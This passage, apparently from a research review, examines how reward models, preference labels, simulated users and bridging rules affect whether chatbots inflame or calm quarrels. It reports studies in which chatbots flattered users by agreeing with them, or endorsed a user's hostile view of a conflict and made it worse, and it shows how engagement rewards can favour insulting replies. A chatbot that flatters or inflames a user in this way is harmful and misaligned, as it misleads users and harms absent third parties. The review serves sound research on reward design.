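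One of the published examples also raises doubts about the judge. In it, a manager is angry with an employee who missed a deadline. Sun and colleagues report a score of −1 for the ordinary assistant and +2 for the one with the new instructions. In both abridged transcripts, however, the manager accepts advice on gentler wording but still worries that the employee won't take the matter seriously. These outcomes seem too similar to justify a three-point difference.

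The experiment changed the assistants' instructions, not their training, and no reward model scored the replies. It suggests that even small models can write more calming replies when told to, so best-of-n selection would have some to choose from, but it doesn't show whether a reward model would score them highest. Researchers could test this by having a reward model score the opening replies in these disputes, then checking whether the higher-scoring replies led to better trajectories.

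### Do calm replies have to be dull?

An early experiment at Facebook suggests that calm replies don't have to be boring. If people did find them boring, any reward based on engagement would work against them. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) studied how chatbots responded when someone objected to an offensive remark. Chatbots of the time often ignored the objection or attacked the person who made it. One answered "no need to attack someone because you think differently" by calling the objector a loser.

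The researchers collected 7,881 short dialogues in which a speaker says something offensive, crowdworkers object, and others write a gracious response on the speaker's behalf. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model on these dialogues, mixed with ordinary chat so that it wouldn't apologise all the time. The model then apologised in about 90% of its responses to criticism, up from 19%.

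Raters then compared the retrained model's responses with those from other sources. Each figure is the percentage of choices that favoured it, and † marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Compared with | Likelier to lead to a civil conversation | More engaging |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 83% | 61%† |
| The original model with a filter that changes the subject | 81% | 65% |
| A model trained on Reddit | 88% | 73% |
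| Responses written by people | 58%† | 47%† |

Raters found the gracious responses at least as engaging as the alternatives from other models. In ordinary conversation, the retrained model did about as well as the original. Raters preferred it in 55% of 125 comparisons, which could be chance. But they were judging how engaging a response seemed, which doesn't show that real users would have kept writing.

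Raters predicted which response would lead to a more civil conversation, but nobody continued those conversations to check, so the civility result has the same weakness as any label on a single reply. Five stock apologies also made up 85% of the model's responses to criticism. When a user exclaimed "Oh that's so sexist!" about the history of voting rights, the model apologised as if it had caused the offence. Accepting criticism gracefully is also easier than calming someone who is angry with a third person, because an apology from the chatbot doesn't address what that person did.

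In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) tried to teach models to stay friendly without giving in. They trained the models on conversations with users low in agreeableness, who tend to be sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure. GPT-4o created these conversations by rewriting about 3,000 ordinary ones so that the user was blunt and the assistant was warm and de-escalating.

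Earlier work found that training for warmth made models less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheung and Yang tested whether it also made them more likely to obey harmful requests. In a preliminary comparison using existing dialogues, training Qwen2.5-7B on a standard collection of empathetic conversations raised the share of harmful requests it obeyed from 40% to 75%, while training it on dialogues with blunt users lowered the share to 36%. In the main experiment, when the researchers rewrote only the user's side, the models became safer but no warmer, and sometimes colder. When they rewrote both sides, all four models became warmer than before training and obeyed fewer harmful requests.

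These results suggest that training can separate warmth from compliance. A chatbot needs that separation to sympathise with the furious user and still decline to help humiliate Tom. But Cheung and Yang measured safety, not how a quarrel develops. In their example of a warm refusal, the model tells someone who wants torture instructions that it isn't sure what they mean and offers to help if they explain. An angry person might find such evasion infuriating.

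### Rewarding what happens later

A developer who wants replies that work out well over several turns can build later turns into the reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulating how a conversation might continue. Given a candidate reply, a language model plays the user and the conversation runs on for a few turns. The procedure repeats this several times, scores each resulting conversation, and averages the scores:

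reward(reply) = average of R*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

The score R* adds a measure of task success to a judge model's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for length. This penalty opposes the "user replied" signal, which rewards a conversation for continuing.

In the quarrel, three continuations of the accusing reply might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, averaging 0.3, while three continuations of the question might score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, averaging 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The question would then be the preferred reply in a preference pair, even if most raters would have chosen the accusation at the first turn.

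Wu and colleagues give a real example from programming. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code straight away but made several assumptions the user hadn't asked for, and the other asked what the user needed. A judge that scored only the immediate reply for helpfulness rated the code higher. The reward that took later turns into account was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a correct solution.

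The method also worked with real people. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

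Wu and colleagues trained their models on writing, coding and mathematics, where the finished work can be compared with a target. A quarrel has no such target, so the developer has to decide what counts as a good ending. The user's mood would be a poor measure, because the user could end the conversation delighted with a plan to humiliate Tom. In the sycophancy experiments, people rated the agreeing chatbot more highly even though it left them less willing to make amends. The user's hostility towards Tom would be a better measure, provided the reward also penalised the chatbot for talking the user out of a fair complaint.

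Rewarding a chatbot for the user's final mood doesn't reliably prevent it from inflaming a quarrel either. *RLVER* (2025) describes a training method that uses a simulated user's emotion score at the end of the conversation as the reward. In an example from *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026), a model trained this way endorsed the user's hostile view of a conflict. The conflict got worse and the emotion score fell to 10. An untrained model that kept repeating general relationship advice ended at 45, and the paper's own model, which recognised that the user wanted credit for their creative work, ended at 98. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the paper's method, but it follows the same pattern as the quarrel with Tom.

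A single score at the end gives every reply in the conversation the same credit, which is part of the difficulty. *EIBench* (2026) describes a training method that adds a reward for each turn, based on whether the simulated user became less upset or more willing to engage. This helps to identify which reply made things worse. But in the invented table above, a reward for the first turn alone would favour the accusation, which lowered hostility from 8 to 7, over the question, which left it at 8. EIBench's method therefore keeps the final result as part of the reward, and uses only that result to evaluate the trained model.

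### When a language model plays the user

All these methods need someone to continue the conversation, and asking real people to do it thousands of times would be slow and expensive. Developers use simulated users instead, but these can react differently from real people, and the chatbot then learns replies suited to the simulation.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the harm this does. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Training against it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Yet when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they chose this assistant over the untrained original only 51% of the time. An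 assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly improve the assistant unless the simulator had learned from real messages.

Simulated users may be especially misleading about anger. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulators dealt with the same customer-service assistant. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators also used less accusatory language and tended to try another approach where a person might write "This is ridiculous". The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

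If simulated users calm down too easily, a reward based on their reactions will give high scores to replies that would fail with a furious person. Simulated users could also be too hard to calm. The most resistant user in the five-turn disputes may have been angrier than most people would be. Without human conversations for comparison, nobody can tell which of those three simulated users was the most realistic.

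A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic. UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, scored 62 out of 100 for its resemblance to people in the customer-service tests. Several ordinary models scored higher, the best of them 76. The researchers attribute UserLM-8B's score to its difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions. A developer would therefore need to test a simulator on the kind of conversation it will be used for, in this case quarrels.

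### Experiments with people in conflict

A few studies put real people into disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in an argument about a basketball jersey. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund, and both sides had posted bad reviews. Some disputes had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

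Another model rated the emotion in the seller's messages on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. People might have cooled down anyway, so the researchers also marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not drop significantly at those points, or after the human mediators' messages. The emotion ratings are rough, with a correlation of 0.58 between the model's ratings of anger and people's.

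Calmer messages didn't clearly lead to more settlements. The parties walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. The 7-point gap between the AI mediator and no mediator has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the study was too small to detect even a fairly large benefit. The AI mediator also had an advantage over the furious user's chatbot, because it had messages from both sides and information on what each wanted most. It often used this information to propose trade-offs, such as a refund in exchange for taking down a review.

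*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 couples who discussed disagreements through a chat app. When someone wrote an aggressive message, the app interrupted before sending it and, in two of its three versions, suggested wording based on Nonviolent Communication. In planned discussions of moderately sensitive topics, couples rated their communication higher with these two versions (median 5.7 out of 7 for both) than with no help (5.0). These are the couples' own ratings, and they knew when the app was helping.

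The couples then used the app for four weeks during arguments that arose naturally. Too few completed this part for a statistical test. Most people preferred the version with longer, warmer advice overall, but several said in their comments that it was easy to ignore in a heated argument and that a brief suggestion was more useful. Calm raters often prefer longer replies, so a reward model trained on their choices could favour advice that an angry person won't read.

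## Preference labels with several criteria

A preference label doesn't record why a reply won. One proposed correction is to collect multi-criteria labels, where raters give each reply a separate score for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, respect and likely effect on the dispute. A developer can then decide how much each quality should count, or reject any reply that scores badly on one of them.

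### How raters score a reply

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a dataset of this kind along with its instructions for raters. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States scored 21,362 replies, most of them written by chatbots. Each prompt came with two replies, and each reply received five scores from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
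|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Gives the user exactly what they were looking for |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary left out |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | The language of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Very long, wordy or detailed |

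Complexity and verbosity describe style, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. Raters also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply counted as unsafe if it contained bullying, harassment, hate speech or even a single curse word.

In one example from the instructions, a user asked how to prevent and treat eczema, and the reply said that their body and soul might be "tainted" and that they needed better hygiene and spiritual guidance. The sample ratings give the reply 3 for coherence, 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and mark it unsafe. A single low score wouldn't show that the reply was clearly written but false and insulting.

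At least three people scored each reply, and two more did so if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Agreement was poor at first, at 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions and stricter checks raised these to 0.71 and 0.39, and the team discarded about half of the ratings.

Under the instructions, raters may assume that the conversation will continue, and the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question. This would help with quarrels, because a reply that asks how the report came to be presented as Tom's could earn full marks.

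But none of the five scores covers respect or escalation. The safety mark comes closest, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the finished dataset excludes unsafe content. A reward model trained on it should therefore get almost no examples of raters marking a reply down for bullying.

### A weighted sum and a minimum

A reward model trained on these labels predicts five numbers instead of one. Chatbot training still needs a single number, so Wang, Dong and colleagues added up three of the predictions:

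score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

A reply that scores 4 on every criterion gets a total of 7.6, and one that scores 3, 3 and 4 gets 6.15. When scores are added like this, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, which is a problem if one of the criteria is engagement.

Suppose raters score the four replies to the furious user on four criteria, and the developer adds an engagement score for how likely the user is to write back. The respect criterion covers Tom as well as the user. The numbers below are invented, and the weights are in brackets.

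| Reply | Correctness (0.2) | Helpfulness (0.2) | Respect (0.1) | Effect on the dispute (0.1) | Engagement (0.4) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Assertive | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Validating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| De-escalating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |

The inflammatory reply does well on correctness because it admits to not knowing who wrote what. It wins overall despite scoring zero for both respect and its effect on the dispute.

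Now suppose the developer first rejects every reply that scores below 2 for respect or correctness, then sends the remaining reply with the highest weighted sum. The de-escalating reply wins. The inflammatory reply is rejected regardless of how much weight engagement has. Without the minimum scores, it would win whenever engagement had more than about 38% of the total weight, if the other weights kept their proportions.

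Engagement can still affect which reply wins, even with the minimum. The validating reply also meets the minimum, and it would outscore the de-escalating one if engagement had more than about 54% of the weight. The developer could prevent this by also requiring a score of at least 2 for the effect on the dispute.

A minimum also depends on accurate scoring. Suppose the reward model wrongly passes 5% of insulting replies, and ten of the chatbot's 20 candidates are insulting. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one insulting reply gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If insulting replies also score highly for engagement, best-of-n selection will tend to pick one that got through.

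Ordinary preference pairs don't support this kind of rule. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to one prompt would change none of its predictions. A score of 2 could therefore be good for one prompt and poor for another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that scores from one Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Models trained on ratings give scores with a fixed meaning, so the researchers recommend them for filtering training data by an absolute cut-off. They didn't train a chatbot with a minimum respect score, and the example above only illustrates the arithmetic.

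### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed set of weights for the criteria may not suit every conversation. Safety matters far more when a user wants help humiliating someone than when they want help with a maths problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that changes the weight of each criterion depending on the prompt, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

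ArmoRM first predicts 19 scores for a reply, including helpfulness, truthfulness, code readability and safety. Most of these rise with length, so it subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to remove the correlation. A small second network then reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The final score is:

score = w₁(prompt) × r₁ + w₂(prompt) × r₂ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉

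Here each r is one of the adjusted scores. The weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the only criteria are helpfulness and safety. A reply that writes the user's post attacking Tom scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and one that offers a message to their manager scores 0.6 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the attack scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the message to the manager scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.48.

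The second network learns these weights from ten preference datasets, which include HH-RLHF and a collection of forum comments. This could bring back the problem the separate scores were supposed to solve. If people tend to prefer hostile replies to certain prompts, the network can learn to give safety less weight for those prompts. None of the 19 scores measures respect or a reply's effect on a dispute.

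### Do separate criteria improve the results?

The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns accuracy and general quality. The table compares reward models that learned one overall judgement with models that learned several criteria. The last row gives results for chatbots trained with two such reward models.

| Test | One overall judgement | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings, RewardBench | 93.0 | 92.4 |
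| ArmoRM and a model of the same size, RewardBench | 83.6 | 89.0 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, RM-Bench hard questions only | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| Chatbots trained with the reward models, Arena Hard v2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because both models learned from the same ratings. The model that predicted only helpfulness did slightly better than the one that predicted all five criteria.

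HelpSteer2 supports the common objection that ratings on different criteria move together. The correlation between its helpfulness and correctness scores was 0.943, so either score accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other, and asking raters about both adds little.

The overlap probably reflects the replies people rated. Nearly all were coherent and the dataset excluded abuse, so they differed mainly in accuracy. A reply about Tom can be accurate but contemptuous, or kind but wrong. A dataset would need many replies like these before a reward model could learn to distinguish accuracy from kindness. Similarly, Pulipaka and colleagues had to write replies that were equally warm but reached different conclusions.

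ArmoRM scored much higher than the single-score model it was built from, but it also learned from different data. It improved most at telling excellent replies from good ones (76.8 against 65.1) and almost as much in mathematics and coding (97.3 against 86.4), which some of its training data covered. On safety, it scored 92.2 against 87.8.

The yes-or-no criteria come from a later change of method at NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate scores with a single choice. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of replies on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The same team then extracted separate criteria from longer comments people had written about the same replies.

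Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 turn each comment into judgements such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". They kept a judgement only if every other person who commented on the reply had made a similar point. This left 1,414 different criteria. The reward model learned to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a reply and one criterion, and the score is:

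score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A developer could ask about any criterion, including whether a reply treats an absent person fairly. The researchers didn't test that criterion, and the most common words in their criteria were clarity, accuracy and relevance.

The reward model improved most on the hard questions in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. On the easy questions, where the reverse is true, it scored slightly lower than the single-score model (85.5 against 89.2). Both changes suggest that length and formatting influenced its scores less. This is the best evidence here that asking about specific qualities stops a reward model from learning to favour incidental ones.

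However, the overall gain of 5.1 points overstates the benefit of learning many criteria. The researchers told the reward model which criterion suited each part of the test. When they asked about accuracy every time, its score fell from 83.6 to 81.9. A version trained only on whether replies were helpful scored 79.9, already above the ordinary preference model, so learning many criteria instead of one added about two points.

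The chatbot result needs similar caution. Arena Hard v2 uses a judge model to compare a chatbot's answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose score is set at 50. Qwen3-32B scored 44.0 before training, 47.5 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 55.6 after training with the one that used yes-or-no criteria. But the model with yes-or-no criteria also produced written reasoning before each score, and the ordinary one didn't, so either the criteria or the reasoning could explain the higher result.

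Giving a criterion a large weight doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will improve on it. Wang, Dong and colleagues gave correctness the largest weight in the weighted sum they used for reinforcement learning, yet the chatbot's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions like those in the test. As with the repairs for hedging, training may also have moved the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored inaccurately.

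### Labels for civility and escalation

Several datasets from 2026 label the qualities that HelpSteer2 leaves out, but in conversations between people. For *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) collected 7,388 pairs of English and Danish social media comments. Raters judged whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the comment it answered. The paper reports constructive elements in about 20% of replies and hateful ones in about 15%.

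Labelling replies on several criteria would separate qualities that a single preference label combines. For example, a reply that defends someone from abuse while insulting the abuser can be labelled both constructive and hateful.

*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) combines eight collections of human discussions, including disputes between Wikipedia editors, and adds measures of escalation and toxicity. *DeEscalWild* (2026) uses recordings of real police encounters to train models in de-escalation. It treats calming someone as a gradual process, which fits the evidence that a single turn does not reliably predict how a quarrel will end.

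As of December 2026, there appears to be no public dataset in which raters scored several chatbot replies to the same angry message on respect and escalation separately. None of the experiments in the table above tests de-escalation directly. The evidence for multi-criteria labels in quarrels therefore comes from other kinds of conversation.

### Do reward models follow the criteria they are given?

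A well-chosen criterion helps only if the reward model applies it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could follow a description of what a user wanted. Four were general language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini, and two were Skywork reward models.

The researchers created 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences. The values came from answers to the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and immigration. The style preferences covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Each model saw a profile and two replies written by GPT-4o, and had to pick the one the user would prefer.

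With no profile, the best model's accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, it reached about 75%. The paper contrasts this with more than 99% when a model saw only the relevant preferences. But the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions, so the 99% is largely a result of how they built the test, though 75% is still rather low.

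When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models usually chose the one that matched the style. On average, they chose it roughly two times in three, a gap of about 33 percentage points. The models did about three points worse when the style was warmth.

This could matter in a quarrel, where a warm tone is style but fairness to someone who isn't there is closer to a value. If a developer asks for both, the reward model might favour a warm reply that endorses the accusation over a plainer one that asks for Tom's side. Ghate and colleagues didn't test this, and stronger judges may have narrowed the gap since 2025.

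The paper is less clear about assertive replies. According to its results, GPT-4.1-Mini stood out for preferring confident wording when it had no profile, but according to its discussion, five of the six models preferred long and confident replies. The questions were about values, so the stronger evidence on hedging, which comes from factual questions, may not apply here.

### Who sets the weights?

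Experts can reasonably disagree about how much respect should count relative to helpfulness. Developers often choose the weights using a benchmark or earlier preference data, which doesn't establish what the weights should be. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected replies on RewardBench, and ArmoRM learned its weights from people's choices.

A single overall score has the same problem, though, because raters weigh the qualities in their heads, where nobody can see how they do it. Separate scores at least let outsiders check whether engagement can outweigh respect. They also make it possible to serve people who want different things. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses HelpSteer2's five criteria to describe many sets of preferences and tests how well models follow each one.

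A developer should not leave all of this to the user. Someone who is furious with Tom might set respect to zero. A minimum for respect towards other people would protect him and still let the user choose the length and tone.

### The cost of more labels

Multi-criteria labels take longer to collect than a single choice. HelpSteer2's raters gave each reply five scores and a safety mark, and ticked boxes for problems such as missing information or contradictions. An average of 3.4 people rated each reply, compared with one for the first version of HelpSteer.

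Careful labels can make up for a small dataset. A reward model trained on about 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 88.8 on RewardBench, while one built from the same language model and trained on HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 comparisons, scored 73.9. Some of that difference must come from HelpSteer2's better replies and stricter quality checks, so it doesn't show that the extra criteria were worth the extra effort.

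Extracting criteria from ordinary comments is cheaper, but it can lose rare complaints. *RLBFF* kept an extracted judgement only if everyone who commented on the reply made a similar point, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million judgements. If only one of three raters noticed that a reply was unfair to Tom, the filter would discard that judgement. A developer might do better to ask every rater directly about respect, and to limit the extra questions to conversations about conflict.

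### Justified anger and bland replies

A respect criterion could make a chatbot bland. In a weighted sum, every extra point for respect raises the total, so the chatbot may add courtesies and avoid saying anything a user might dislike. This would be a loss, because PRISM participants disliked evasion at least as much as strong opinions. One solution is to require a minimum level of respect and leave respect out of the sum. Replies that meet the minimum are then scored on correctness and helpfulness, with no credit for extra politeness.

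A rule that counts rude words could penalise justified anger and miss hostility that is politely worded. Under HelpSteer2's safety rule, "He had no damn right to hit you" would fail because it contains a curse word. A courteous message inviting the whole company to despise a colleague contains none, so a rater in a hurry might pass it.

Dencker and colleagues gave their raters better instructions for judging accusations. Under these, calling someone racist without explaining why isn't constructive, but doing so with reasons can be. A comment that accuses someone of being hateful isn't itself hateful unless it also degrades them. By the same standard, a chatbot could tell a user that Tom had behaved badly if the edit history showed it, but it couldn't call him a snake.

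Raters still often disagree about how to apply the standard. On the English tweets, agreement was 0.45 for constructive comments and 0.46 for hateful ones, where 1 is perfect, even though the raters had trained together on the first 200 tweets. One rater may see a reply as fair criticism and another may see it as an attack, and averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

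## Rewarding replies that opposed people both accept

Instead of averaging scores when raters disagree about a reply, a developer can look for a reply that people on both sides would accept. The model still learns from people's preferences, but the reward depends on approval from both sides.

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a version of this for social media called bridging-based ranking. A post ranks highly if people who usually disagree with each other both approve of it. This differs from majority approval, because 20% of users could hate a post that the other 80% like. The two sides don't have to agree with the post, as long as both react well to it.

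The ranking system first has to identify who usually disagrees with whom, which it can do from past votes. Community Notes, a feature on X that adds corrections to misleading posts, works this way. Contributors rate proposed notes, and X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints found it helpful. Perspective's "bridging" attributes, by contrast, describe a comment's wording and don't record who approves of it.

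Suppose 100 raters judge three replies to the user who is furious with Tom. Their past votes show that 70 usually believe the accuser and 30 usually believe the accused. The approval rates below are invented.

| Reply | 70 raters who usually believe accusers | 30 raters who usually believe the accused | All raters | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is a snake." | 50% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
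| "Tom stole your work." | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| "How did the report come to be presented as his?" | 60% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

The accusation has the highest overall approval, but a bridging rule that scores each reply by the lower of the two groups' approval rates picks the question. Weighting the groups equally would also pick the question, which would average 65% to the accusation's 50%. But if 100% of one group and 35% of the other approved of the accusation, it would win on the equally weighted average. The bridging rule would still pick the question, because higher approval on the user's side can't make up for low approval on Tom's.

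### Predicting what each person would accept

The most developed example of this approach with language models is DeepMind's *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked small groups of people in the UK to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then used each group's opinions to write 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on.

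An ordinary reward model would give each statement one score for everyone. Bakker and colleagues trained theirs to read one person's written opinion along with the statement and predict how far that person would agree. It therefore gave each statement a separate score for every member of the group. They combined the scores with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

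Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n people, and α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined when α is 1, so W is defined there as the nth root of the product of the scores.

Suppose four people would give one statement scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1, and would each give another a 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6. With α at 1, the first scores only about 5.2, so the second ranks higher.

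In the experiments, however, changing the rule made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating from the person who agreed least. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The ranking step as a whole raised agreement by 0.12 on the study's logistic scale, compared with 0.40 for the earlier fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate statements that people had rated as high quality.

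More than 70% of the time, the complete system's statements still beat those of models that had only received instructions or examples. Participants also preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion from another group member about 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions weren't trying to find common ground. When group members had started on different sides of a question, everyone at least mildly agreed with a statement from the system in 41% of cases.

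### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A session had five steps:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, wrote an opinion in private.
2. The system generated candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predicted rankings to choose a few to show the group.
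3. Members ranked those statements, and the winner went back to them for written criticism.
4. The system used the criticism to write revised statements, which the members also ranked.
5. Members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The system combined the rankings using the Schulze method, an election rule that compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does, the winner depends on how strongly each one beat the others. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

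This is closer to majority rule than to bridging. If three people in a group of five rank a statement first, it wins every comparison by at least three to two, even if the other two reject it.

Minority opinions had more weight in the statements than the rule guarantees. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the statements. Those opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 after the round of criticism.

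The researchers compared the system with human mediators by having one person in each of 75 groups write a statement, with some training and a bonus for winning. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The system's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

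The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so an even split scores 0 and a unanimous group 100. This gap rose by about eight points on average across three sets of groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not change, so seeing the other side's view wasn't enough.

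Some of the movement may have come from the procedure rather than the AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. People also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform. Hale and Gratch's AI mediator calmed people's messages without clearly producing more settlements. A blog post in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That side matters a great deal in a quarrel, since a well-drafted joint statement about the report doesn't replace an apology from Tom.

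### Bridging and engagement on real feeds

Chatbot developers might avoid a bridging reward if it made people use their products less. The best evidence on this comes from social media, although few experiments have directly tested approval from both sides.

The largest of these studies, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), came close. It used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced political and social posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

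Diverse Approval did not significantly reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, although the estimate was toward a reduction. It also reduced the time people spent on X. The result is disappointing for bridging but not decisive, because a language model predicted what each side would approve of, and the effects in this experiment were so small that one could easily go undetected in a group of 1,433 people.

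The five alternatives together reduced the researchers' index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with two alternatives that inserted posts from accounts they didn't follow.

Two alternatives used Perspective's bridging attributes. Moving constructive posts up the feed had no significant effect on partisan hostility, but the version that also moved toxic and outraged posts down reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the two, so this is only weak evidence that a reward for constructive replies may also need a penalty for hostile ones.

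Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested such a penalty on its own. For a week, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down people's feeds on X. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment that added such posts, users' feelings cooled by 2.5 points.

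The preprint reported no significant effect on engagement. According to ScienceBlog, however, the published version found that people whose feeds contained less of this content spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. The penalty therefore seems to have modestly reduced overall engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues also found that the hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, which counts against the idea that provocation reliably holds attention.

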